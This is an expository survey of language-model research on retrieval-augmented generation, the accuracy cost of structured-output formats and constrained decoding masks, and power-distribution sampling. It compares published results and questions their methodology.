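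Retrieved facts helped less consistently than retrieved sentences. Li, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Lexically-constrained Text Generation through Commonsense Knowledge Extraction and Injection*, gave the UniLM model relations from a database of everyday knowledge, such as that cheese is found on pizza. At best, its SPICE score rose only from 30.2 to 30.6. KG-BART, which used such relations with additional training, scored 32.7, compared with 30.6 for BART-Large. Retrieved sentences have an advantage over facts because they show how the things fit together in one scene, which is the hard part of the task.

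### More of the words, and different scenes

Retrieval can raise coverage by giving the model sentences that contain a required word and show where it fits, but unlike a lexical constraint, it doesn't guarantee that the word will appear. For *trailer, shirt, side, sit, road*, T5 alone wrote "A man sits on the side of a trailer and a shirt", leaving out *road*. All three sentences from RE-T5's simple search mentioned the side of a road. With them, the model wrote about a man in a tan shirt sitting by a road, but it dropped *trailer*. It used all five words only with the trained search.

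Retrieval can also make outputs more varied, because each retrieved sentence suggests its own scene. He and colleagues give an example with the words *eye, hang, head, shut, squeeze*. When the search found a sentence about a baby in a blue shirt, DKMR2 wrote about one who "hangs his head and squeezes his eyes shut". When another version of the search found a sentence about a laughing young woman, the output was "A young woman with closed eyes holding the head."

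These are single examples, and the second output omits some of the required words. He and colleagues didn't measure diversity. The outputs may also become more alike if every sample starts from the same retrieved sentence.

### Telling composition from copying

CommonGen keeps every pair of test words out of its training data, but retrieval partly undoes this precaution. RE-T5 retrieves only from sentences that contain at least two of the required words, so it searches for the combinations that the training data leaves out.

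A copy baseline shows how well a system could score by copying alone. It returns the retrieved sentence unchanged and scores it as if a model had written it. The table gives the results from Fan and colleagues, who searched both a caption-like collection and Wikipedia.

| Output | BLEU | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BART alone | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Caption-like sentence, unchanged | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| BART with the caption-like sentence | 32.4 | 32.7 |
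| Wikipedia sentence, unchanged | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| BART with the Wikipedia sentence | 30.3 | 31.8 |

Copying a caption-like sentence, without using a language model to write anything, scored higher on BLEU than BART did. The Wikipedia sentences were poor answers on their own, but they gave BART about two thirds of the SPICE gain that captions did, so BART must have been doing more than copying whole sentences. RE-T5's copy baseline also suggests this, since it scored 29.6 on SPICE, below the 30.8 that T5 scored without retrieval.

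Another control measures the overlap between each output and its source. In the sentence about piercing an ear, eight of the nine words, counting inflected forms, come from the retrieved sentence, and the ninth was in the word list. Such high overlap makes the output weak evidence that the model could have composed the scene itself, though it doesn't prove that the model couldn't.

Both RE-T5 and DKMR2 removed CommonGen's own sentences from their collections, but near-copies could remain, and DKMR2's results on two versions of the test give some reason for concern. The second version has the same word sets but hides its reference answers, and He and colleagues describe it as having one more human answer per set. BART-Large's BLEU score rose from 26.3 on the first version to 31.8 on the second, as expected with more references to match, but DKMR2's fell from 64.2 to 44.3, which an extra reference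 can't easily explain. Perhaps the retrieved captions closely resembled the public answers but not the hidden ones. DKMR2 still led on the hidden version, with a SPICE score of 34.6 against 28.0 for BART-Large, but remained far below the human score.

The strictest control uses word sets that have no source sentence. Researchers could remove from the collection every sentence that contains two or more of the required words, or report separate scores for sets where the search finds no such sentence. They could also draw the words at random, since few sentences would combine them.

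Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) did something similar for nearest-neighbour models in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*. The usual Wikipedia test shares much of its vocabulary with the stored text, so they made a new test from articles with many rare word sequences. Neighbours lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original test, but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on the new one. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours gave the right token a lower average probability than GPT-2 did, mostly because the search failed to find it. On average, the gain came from common tokens, although Khandelwal and colleagues had suggested from individual examples that the method helps most with rare names and facts. The year of the Dreadnought's launch may be one such fact.

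### What a model knows with and without retrieval

For factual questions, the simplest control is to ask the same model without retrieved text. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports this control for two seven-billion-parameter models, with Wikipedia as the source for both kinds of retrieval. The table gives scores out of 100. "Prompt" means five retrieved documents in the prompt, and "neighbours" means a nearest-neighbour mixture with λ = 0.1.

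| Questions | Llama 2 alone | Prompt | Neighbours | Mistral alone | Prompt | Neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 23.2 | 14.6 | 23.2 | 20.6 | 22.6 | 21.1 |
| WebQA | 32.1 | 36.7 | 33.5 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 30.5 |
| TriviaQA | 56.9 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 35.5 | 32.3 |
| HotpotQA | 22.7 | 19.6 | 22.7 | 21.0 | 29.8 | 21.2 |
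| Average | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 33.4 | 32.6 |

Mistral answered more than half of the TriviaQA questions correctly from its weights alone, and adding documents lowered its score. On HotpotQA, which often requires facts from two articles, the documents raised Mistral's score a lot but lowered Llama 2's. In one of the paper's examples, the search found the right information, but other details in the documents led the model to a wrong answer. A score with retrieval can therefore understate what a model knows as well as overstate it. The paper used both kinds of retrieval as baselines for its own method, so more careful tuning might have improved their results.

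Newer models gained more from retrieval. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao et al., 2026) tested five Qwen3 base models on biology, law and finance. Five retrieved documents lowered the smallest model's average score from 15.7 to 14.1 but raised the other four models' averages by 3.4 to 4.9 points.

### Nearest neighbours and reasoning

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether better next-token predictions lead to better answers. They gave three models of seven or eight billion parameters neighbours retrieved from either mathematics textbooks or a mixture of Wikipedia, news and reviews. Retrieving from the textbooks lowered Llama 2's perplexity on similar textbooks from 7.90 to 7.23, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 14.8% to 13.5%.

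In one question, the task is to count the instruments in a list of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The model alone correctly answered 11. With retrieval, the neighbours included passages about the length of a password and the total time for a delivery route, because those passages also led up to a number. They raised the probability of numbers such as 10 and 14, and the final answer was 10. The search finds text where the same kind of word comes next, but the right number depends on a calculation that isn't in any of the neighbours.

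Geng, Zhao and Rush conclude that retrieving neighbours helps with tasks that depend on memory but hurts reasoning. The evidence that it helps is weaker. Their memory tasks included judging sentiment and sorting texts by topic, where most gains were small and some scores fell. They counted Natural Questions as a reasoning task, although many of its questions can be answered with a single fact. One model correctly named Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK, but with retrieval it switched to Asda, because the phrase "supermarket giant" came before Asda's name in a stored news story.

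The researchers also tested perfect retrieval by ensuring that the right answer was among the neighbours. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA. So poor retrieval caused many of the errors, but about half of the answers were still wrong. The largest store held only 610 million tokens, and they leave open whether larger stores or models would change the result.

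Later work by Cao and colleagues partly addresses this with a memory module, a small language model trained to imitate the neighbours' votes while also predicting the real next token. They mix its probabilities with the main model's and do no search during generation. In the earlier examples, the module gave "1906" a probability of 98.7% and "on" 40.1%, so it kept the factual gain without losing much on the ordinary word.

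*Memory Decoder at Scale* extends this to modules with up to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. A module of equal size raised a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's TriviaQA score from 8.3 to 17.1. It also helped with some questions that need several facts, raising a 1.4-billion-parameter model's 2WikiMultiHopQA score from 16.9 to 22.6. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, no model gained more than 0.3 points, which fits the earlier finding. But all the LogiQA scores were below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test could hardly have detected a small improvement in reasoning.

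Copying can still occur when the search is removed. Wei and colleagues gave a biology module the first eight tokens of answers from its training data. It reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model trained on the same data in the ordinary way. Checking for overlap is also harder with such a module, because there is no retrieved passage to compare with the output.

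## Whether format constraints lower accuracy

Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether asking a model for JSON makes its answers worse or changes only how it writes them down. They also disagree about whether any loss comes from the request in the prompt or the mask in the decoder. This loss, called the format tax, is accuracy with free-form output minus accuracy when the output must follow a format.

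### The last-letter puzzle

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON. Reasoning got worse under the formats, and stricter formats generally hurt more. The formats had just two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so that a complicated schema couldn't explain the result. But on several classification tasks, the restricted outputs did better than free text.

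The worst result came from a puzzle in which the model must join the last letters of four names. For example, Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen give NRDN. Llama 3 8B solved about 70% of these puzzles when answering in ordinary text and fewer than 10% in JSON.

Kurt's *Say What You Mean* is a reply on behalf of .txt, which makes Outlines. The company has a commercial interest in structured output, but anyone can check the main objection, which concerns the prompts, against the data Tam and colleagues released. The free-form prompt spelled out how the answer should look, while the JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields.

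Kurt also objected to the scoring, in which a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, picked the final answer out of each free-form reply. In one set of recorded replies, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a few looser patterns, so the scoring method alone could change the result by 26 points.

With a new prompt that showed a complete JSON example, Llama 3 8B solved 73% of the puzzles without a mask and 77% with one. Most of the original drop in accuracy was therefore due to the prompt. The four-point gain is much weaker evidence that masking helps, since it is a difference of six puzzles out of 150. Kurt's mask also allowed only answers of four capital letters, which gave the decoder information about the answer as well as the format. On two other tasks, structured outputs scored one and three points higher than free text.

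### Separating the request from the mask

A fair test keeps the prompt the same and switches the mask on and off. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) reports such a test with ten models and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The models answered competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The table shows each model's average accuracy with free-form output, in percent, and the change under a format, in percentage points.

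| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Requested and masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
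| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Lee and colleagues compared every combination of model, task and format for the first six models, which have open weights. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations. In 36 of those 39, the prompt alone produced a significant effect. The mask had a significant effect in 15 combinations, including three where the prompt had none. On average, the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Asking for JSON also made models' answers more alike, as Parikh found.

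Poor prompts can't fully explain the loss this time. Lee and colleagues tried prompts with the full grammar, with worked examples, and with both, and most of the loss remained.

In some cases, the mask had a much larger effect than it did on average. On mathematics in JSON, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points without the mask and 12.7 with it, while SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 and 22.8. The six open models lost an average of 6.6 points on this combination without the mask and 11.0 with it, so the mask accounted for about 40% of the total loss. In other cases, the mask helped. Nemotron 3 Nano lost 24.7 points on mathematics when LaTeX was requested only in the prompt, but 4.2 when the decoder enforced it.

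The three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better on the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues read 100 of each model's improved answers and found that the free-form versions had mostly failed because of real reasoning errors, so the template may have helped the models keep track of the clues. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell sharply when the decoder enforced any format except JSON. On mathematics in XML it lost 59.4 points, because it filled the answer field with remarks about how to solve the problem instead of solving it. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model's structured output mainly on JSON.

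The scoring method affected the measured loss in accuracy here too. Lee and colleagues first marked the mathematics answers with a program, but it often missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. When they switched to a language model as judge, the average loss on mathematics fell from 10.1 points to 6.6. They also gave credit for right answers in the wrong format. This is sensible for studying reasoning, but it leaves out the main benefit of a mask, which raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

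Lee and colleagues conclude that merely asking for a format lowers accuracy by compressing or redirecting the reasoning the model writes out. Of the formatted outputs, 71% were shorter than the free-form ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Models most often went from a right answer to a wrong one on questions where the format had shortened or lengthened the output most. These data fit the conclusion, but some of the changed answers would have changed anyway, because the models sampled at temperature 1 and answered each question only once per setting.

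Asking for LaTeX also lowered writing quality scores, by 4.8 to 15.7 points depending on the model. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the drop was not simply a penalty for visible LaTeX commands.

### A study that blames the mask

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same comparison and got nearly the opposite result. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH-500, the mathematics problems that Lee and colleagues used. Asking for JSON lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by about 20 more. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, scored 71.4% with a plain prompt, 71.2% when asked for JSON and 43.6% under the mask.

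Another table in the same paper may reconcile the two studies. When an answer had to be both correct and valid JSON, the 7B model scored 40.4% with the prompt alone, slightly less than with the mask. So without the mask, it apparently solved many problems but didn't give the answers in valid JSON. The 20-point drop would then come from comparing models that often didn't follow the format with models that had to. Under the stricter scoring, masking changed the six models' results by between −0.4 and +3.4 points, so a user who needed valid JSON would have lost almost no accuracy by using the mask.

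This can't explain everything, because in Lee and colleagues' experiments, models that failed to follow the format lost about as much accuracy as those that followed it. The two studies also used different models and schemas.

Reddy and colleagues explain the damage by what they call feasible mass, the total probability m_t that the model gives to valid tokens at step t. Masking divides the probability of each valid token by m_t. Over a whole output, the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the model's own is the expected value of

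log(1/m₁) + log(1/m₂) + … + log(1/m_T)

If the model is more likely to begin with "The answer is" and gives an opening brace a probability of 1%, the first term is log 100, or 4.6. Reddy and colleagues argue that after a series of such steps, the model is continuing text it would almost never have written on its own, which makes its answers less reliable.

The sum measures how far the output has moved, though, and some of that movement is harmless. An opening brace adds 4.6 to the sum whether or not the answer after it is right. In one of the paper's examples, the masked model was asked for x in 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. The correct answer is 14. A simpler explanation for this error is that the schema had a field for the answer but none for working, so the model had to answer before it had finished the calculation.

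Masking helps most when a malformed answer is useless. On FOLIO, a test that requires translating English into formal logic, the same six models scored between 0% and 1% when the prompt only described the notation, and between 15% and 23% with a mask.

### Why a mask cannot lower the chance of a valid answer

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, published a proof in October 2026 that masking does no harm under certain conditions. Suppose the model has already written its reasoning r, and let y be the right answer in the required format. With m_t as before, but measured along the tokens of y, the probability of y under the mask is

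q(y | x, r) = p(y | x, r) / (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)

Each m_t is at most 1, so q is at least as large as p. It is strictly larger if, at any step, the mask removes a token with nonzero probability.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that masking distorts a model's distribution, because the two results compare masking with different baselines. In the example with five binary digits, each string that begins with 1 has probability 1/32 with or without the mask, while the conditional distribution would give it 1/17. A mask therefore never does worse than taking one sample and counting an invalid output as a failure, but it can do worse than sampling again until the output is valid.

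The proof also depends on how the test scores a right answer in the wrong format. Suppose a field accepts only digits, and the model would write "14" with probability 50%, "x = 14" with probability 30% and "27" with probability 20%. The mask rules out "x = 14", and the other two rise to 71% and 29%. If the correct answer is 14 and only valid outputs count, masking raises accuracy from 50% to 71%. If the test also accepts "x = 14", masking lowers accuracy from 80% to 71%. Lee and colleagues accepted right answers in the wrong format, so the small masking losses they found don't contradict the proof.

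Some of the largest gains that Nguyen and colleagues report are due to strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school mathematics in JSON without a mask and 86.7% with one, but only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs counted as readable. Models often put correct JSON inside a Markdown code block, which Nguyen and colleagues counted as a failure, although a simple program could have removed the wrapping. They justify the rule by saying that the prompt hadn't asked for a code block and the mask would have forbidden one.

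Another condition is that the reasoning stays fixed. If the reasoning is a field in the JSON object, the mask can change it, which may make the answer worse. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accuracy could then rise or fall. Their proof covers a mask on the final answer, but much of the dispute has been about models that reason inside the format.

A mask can also lower accuracy by rejecting the right answer. *Language Models Need Some Space* reports that masks for programming languages often reject some valid programs, and that overly strict masks can make the generated code significantly less likely to work. Nguyen and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they made models label film reviews with words such as "enjoyable" or "disappointing" instead of "positive" or "negative". Qwen3-4B's accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 83.4%.

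A result from May 2026 looks like a counterexample to the proof. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5 1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into JSON calls to a calendar program. Every output was valid with or without a mask, but accuracy was 91.5% with the prompt alone and only 48.0% with the mask. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking alone could hardly have caused this, because a mask that accepts every valid output removes almost nothing when the model's output is almost always valid. Something else must have differed between the two runs. The decoder may have required one field order, or spacing that the model wouldn't have chosen. The sampling settings, which Ray doesn't give, may also have differed. The result is still a useful warning to anyone deploying such a system, because the calendar program would have accepted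 all of those wrong meetings.

### Telling the decoder what the answer looks like

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a format constraint, which fixes only the structure around the answer, from a validity constraint, which also limits the answer itself. For the last-letter puzzle, their validity constraint allowed only four-letter answers. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when models reasoned freely and then gave the answer in JSON.

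| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

The format constraint had almost no effect on most of the models, because they were already writing valid JSON. The validity constraint helped all of them, and Llama 3 8B gained the most, 17.4 points.

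The paper's examples show where these gains come from. In one, the model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday". When the constraint limited it to four letters, it wrote "aady". In another, it listed o, y, a and a but wrote "oya", and the constraint made it add the missing letter. The constraint also removed the spaces from "H E N E", which a better scoring program could have done afterwards.

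So the decoder mostly corrected mistakes in copying an answer that the model had already worked out. It could do so because someone had supplied the answer's length. The length is often known in practice, as with a date or a postcode, and using it takes almost no extra work. But scores from decoders with and without this information aren't comparable.

A tighter schema can also lower accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues required the answer field to hold a number instead of a string, masked accuracy on school mathematics dropped from 49.4% to 45.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They report a much larger drop for a 3-billion-parameter model, from 81.6% to 63.0%, but their main results list a starting score of 73.2% for that model, so the size of its loss is uncertain. The proof doesn't rule out such losses, because the tighter schema forbids some answers that used to count as right, such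 as a correct number in quotation marks.

Nguyen and colleagues also constrained the reasoning by forcing it to begin with "Let's think step by step". This raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on school mathematics from 75.8% to 77.7%. It lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the 2026 AIME competition, which has harder problems, from 62.2% to 55.6%, though AIME scores varied by several points from run to run.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

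If accuracy falls because the model reasons and formats at the same time, the obvious remedy is to separate the two steps. There is also a theoretical argument for this. Each token a model writes gives it another round of computation, so a model that must answer at once can do only a limited amount. According to Lee and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues proved in 2025 that a language model with a finite set of permitted outputs and no room to reason can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Banerjee and colleagues' method, CRANE, alternates between free reasoning and masked output.

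Draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the method that Reddy and colleagues propose, has two steps:

1. The model answers the question freely, with no mask.
2. The decoder adds this draft to the prompt, and the same model or another one writes the final output under the mask.

When the draft is in its context, the model gives the required brackets and field names a higher probability, so the mask changes the model's probabilities less. On school mathematics, this raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 15.24% to 39.0%, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. The extra step took little time on a fast processor: the 7-billion-parameter model finished the MATH-500 test in 1.78 minutes instead of 1.57.

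Some of the gain comes from generating more tokens. On MATH-500, the method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 15.0% to 38.2%, but only from 14.0% to 17.4% when each method had a total of 600 tokens. The draft also limits accuracy, because the second step rarely corrects it. Depending on the model, a wrong draft led to a right final answer in 0.2% to 3.3% of cases. A right draft stayed right in only 73% to 84% of cases, which is surprisingly low for what is mostly a copying task.

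Lee and colleagues tested a similar procedure, in which a second call rewrites a free-form answer in the required format. Compared with answering directly in the format, it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations, lowered it in two, and raised it by 6.8 points on average. On the science questions, five of the six open models did better than with free-form output alone, so the second call must have done more than reformat. It may have completed answers that the first call left unfinished. The procedure also reduced Qwen3-32B's loss of writing quality when using LaTeX from 6.8 points to 0.5.

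Reasoning models can get a similar benefit within one call, because they write their reasoning in a separate section before the visible answer. When Lee and colleagues turned reasoning on, accuracy rose by 9.2 points on average, but it fell significantly in 11 of the 72 combinations, and the damage to writing remained. Reddy and colleagues had less success with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which scored 63.2% on MATH-500 with free-form answers and 51.2% when a mask constrained only the answer. The score was 62.6% when a second small model did the formatting.

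Two calls use roughly twice as many tokens as one. InWriting, the method that produced the results in the last table, needs only one call. The model reasons freely until it would normally stop, then the decoder switches on the mask and the model adds a JSON object containing the answer. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, this step added fewer than 15 tokens.

### Which models lose most

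Small models can lose the most accuracy. Ray tested three models with fewer than two billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, using a schema that allowed only the answer. The share of correct answers was 19.7% when a prompt asked for JSON and 11.0% when a mask enforced the schema. But many of the correct answers in the unmasked outputs were in invalid JSON, so the share that were both correct and usable by a program fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

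The kind of error changed much more. Valid outputs with wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A program can detect an error when the JSON is broken, and the mask removed that signal. Usable accuracy also changed differently across models, falling 12.6 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B but rising from about 3% to 18.7% for SmolLM2, which was bad at writing JSON unaided.

In a smaller trial with four models, Ray compared several schemas. The share of usable, correct answers was 26.8% with the answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema had a field for a short explanation, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem first. The trial had only 20 problems of each type, so the exact figures matter less than the order, which agrees with the larger studies.

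Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap between weak and strong models. On the last-letter puzzle with format and validity constraints, Llama 3 8B solved 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON object and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 93.3% and 95.7%. But Kurt had got 77% from a Llama 3 model of the same size reasoning inside JSON, using a prompt with a worked example, while Nguyen and colleagues gave no examples in this test. So a better prompt may remove most of the loss even for a weak model.

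Training on instructions may also make a difference. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contain the right answer on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase in a given passage.

| Model | Base, free | Base, masked | Trained, free | Trained, masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
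| Llama 3 8B | 42.5 | 59.6 | 75.1 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek | 75.9 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4 | 58.1 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0 | 38.0 | 59.4 | 50.6 |

Schall and de Melo conclude that a mask often helps base models and often hurts instruction-trained ones. The evidence for the harm is stronger. All six instruction-trained models lost accuracy, including Phi-3, which had no base version in the test. Only two of the five base models gained, and again only two gained on a test of following instructions. Schall and de Melo's explanation is that instruction training strongly biases a model toward replying in ordinary sentences, and the mask forces it to use wording to which it assigns a lower probability.

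The scoring may have exaggerated the losses. A free-form reply could be up to 64 tokens long and counted as right if the phrase appeared anywhere in it, so a long reply had more chances to match than a short JSON field. Schall and de Melo also chose the best prompt separately for each model, task and decoding method, so their figures combine the effects of the prompt and the mask.

Format constraints seem to affect stronger models less. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that the same way of prompting for structured reasoning can leave strong models unaffected and severely harm weaker ones. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, studied GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks. Simple comparisons of scores suggested that structured output helped in some cases, hurt in others and made no difference in the rest. They then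 used causal inference, a set of statistical methods for telling causes from coincidences, to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 cases, and in three of the other five the wording of the instructions also had an effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was less sensitive to the format than GPT-4o.

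## Sampling methods that draw more ability from the same weights

A model can score low because of the decoding method rather than the model itself. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. The right answer is three times as likely as any other, but a single random sample is wrong 70% of the time. A sampler that favours the model's most probable outputs would do better, without needing any outside information about the question. Latent ability is the ability that such a sampler can draw from unchanged weights. Self-consistency draws out some of it by choosing the most common answer among many samples, while power sampling changes the distribution from which a single output is drawn.

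### The power distribution

The power distribution raises the probability of each whole output to a power α greater than 1, then rescales:

π(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x)^α

If each answer above corresponds to one output, α = 4 raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 92%. As α grows, all the probability moves to the most probable output, which for translation models was often the empty string. A useful α is therefore above 1 but not too large.

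Low-temperature sampling with t = 1/α applies the power to each next token separately, while the power distribution applies it to whole outputs. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that the results differ. Suppose the first token *a* leads to one output with probability 0.40, and *b* leads to two outputs with probability 0.30 each, so the model starts with *b* 60% of the time. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling gives *a* a weight of 0.40⁴ = 0.0256 and *b* a weight of 0.60⁴ = 0.1296, so it picks *a* about 16% of the time. The power distribution raises each output's probability to the power before adding them up. The weight of *a* is still 0.0256, but that of *b* is only 2 × 0.30⁴ = 0.0162, so *a* is picked about 61% of the time.

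| Output | Model | Low temperature | Power distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one after a | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| Each of the two after b | 30% | 42% | 19% |

Low temperature made the most probable output rarer than it was under the unmodified model.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which this affects accuracy. A model asked for 2 + 2 starts to plan 40% of the time and guesses the other 60%. It is right 95% of the time when it plans and 55% of the time when it guesses. Overall, it answers correctly 71% of the time with plain sampling, 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution with α = 4.

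They also proved that the exact rule for the next token v is

π(v | text so far) ∝ p(v | text so far)^α × ζ(v)

where ζ(v) is the sum, over all continuations after v, of their probabilities raised to the power α. In the example with a and b, ζ(a) = 1 and ζ(b) = 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. Like the look-ahead terms in guided decoding, ζ is infeasible to compute for real outputs.

### Rewriting the text and keeping the better version

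Karan and Du avoid computing ζ by using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare the probabilities of two texts. Their sampler writes up to 3,072 tokens in blocks of 192:

1. Add a block to the text, sampling at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything after it, again at temperature 0.25.
3. Compute A, the smaller of 1 and [p(new)^α / p(old)^α] × [q(old | new) / q(new | old)], where q(new | old) is the probability that step 2 turns the old text into the new one.
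4. Keep the new text with probability A. Otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then start the next block.

The second ratio in step 3 corrects for texts that low-temperature sampling proposes too often. Suppose the old text is one of the b outputs and a rewrite from the first token gives the a output. The ratio of powers is (0.40/0.30)⁴ = 3.16, and low temperature proposes that b output 2.53 times as often as the a output. The product is 8, so the sampler always accepts this change and accepts the reverse one time in eight. After enough steps, the a output would come up 61% of the time, as it should.

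Karan and Du compared the sampler with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO's training problems came from the same collection as the mathematics test, MATH500. The other tests were HumanEval (short Python problems) and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The table shows the percentage correct with one final answer per question.

| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
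| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
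| Phi-3.5-mini, code | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

On mathematics, power sampling gave the two Qwen models about 86% of the gain from reinforcement learning, without training. But most of that came from lowering the temperature, which alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained. A model's unaided score therefore means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

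Sampling's lead over reinforcement learning on code is less impressive than it looks, because the training used only mathematics. Phi-3.5-mini is a poor test of what reinforcement learning can do, since training barely improved its mathematics and made its code worse. Oddly, two different Qwen models have identical scores at temperature 1 on both code and science.

The sampler uses a lot of compute. Its rewrites can start anywhere in the output, so their total length grows with the square of the output's length. For a mathematics answer of average length, 679 tokens, Karan and Du estimate that the sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

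### Faster versions

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues replaced the repeated rewriting with a direct estimate of ζ. Their sampler considers eight candidates at a time, writes eight trial continuations for each, and estimates ζ from the continuations' probabilities. It also corrects the bias caused by dividing one estimate by another. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average time per mathematics problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, and accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 74.8% for the original sampler. On code, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 62.2% to 75.6%.

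With voting over 16 samples (self-consistency), Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 78.9% of the mathematics problems, slightly more than the version trained with reinforcement learning. Power sampling did better than voting in most of the other comparisons.

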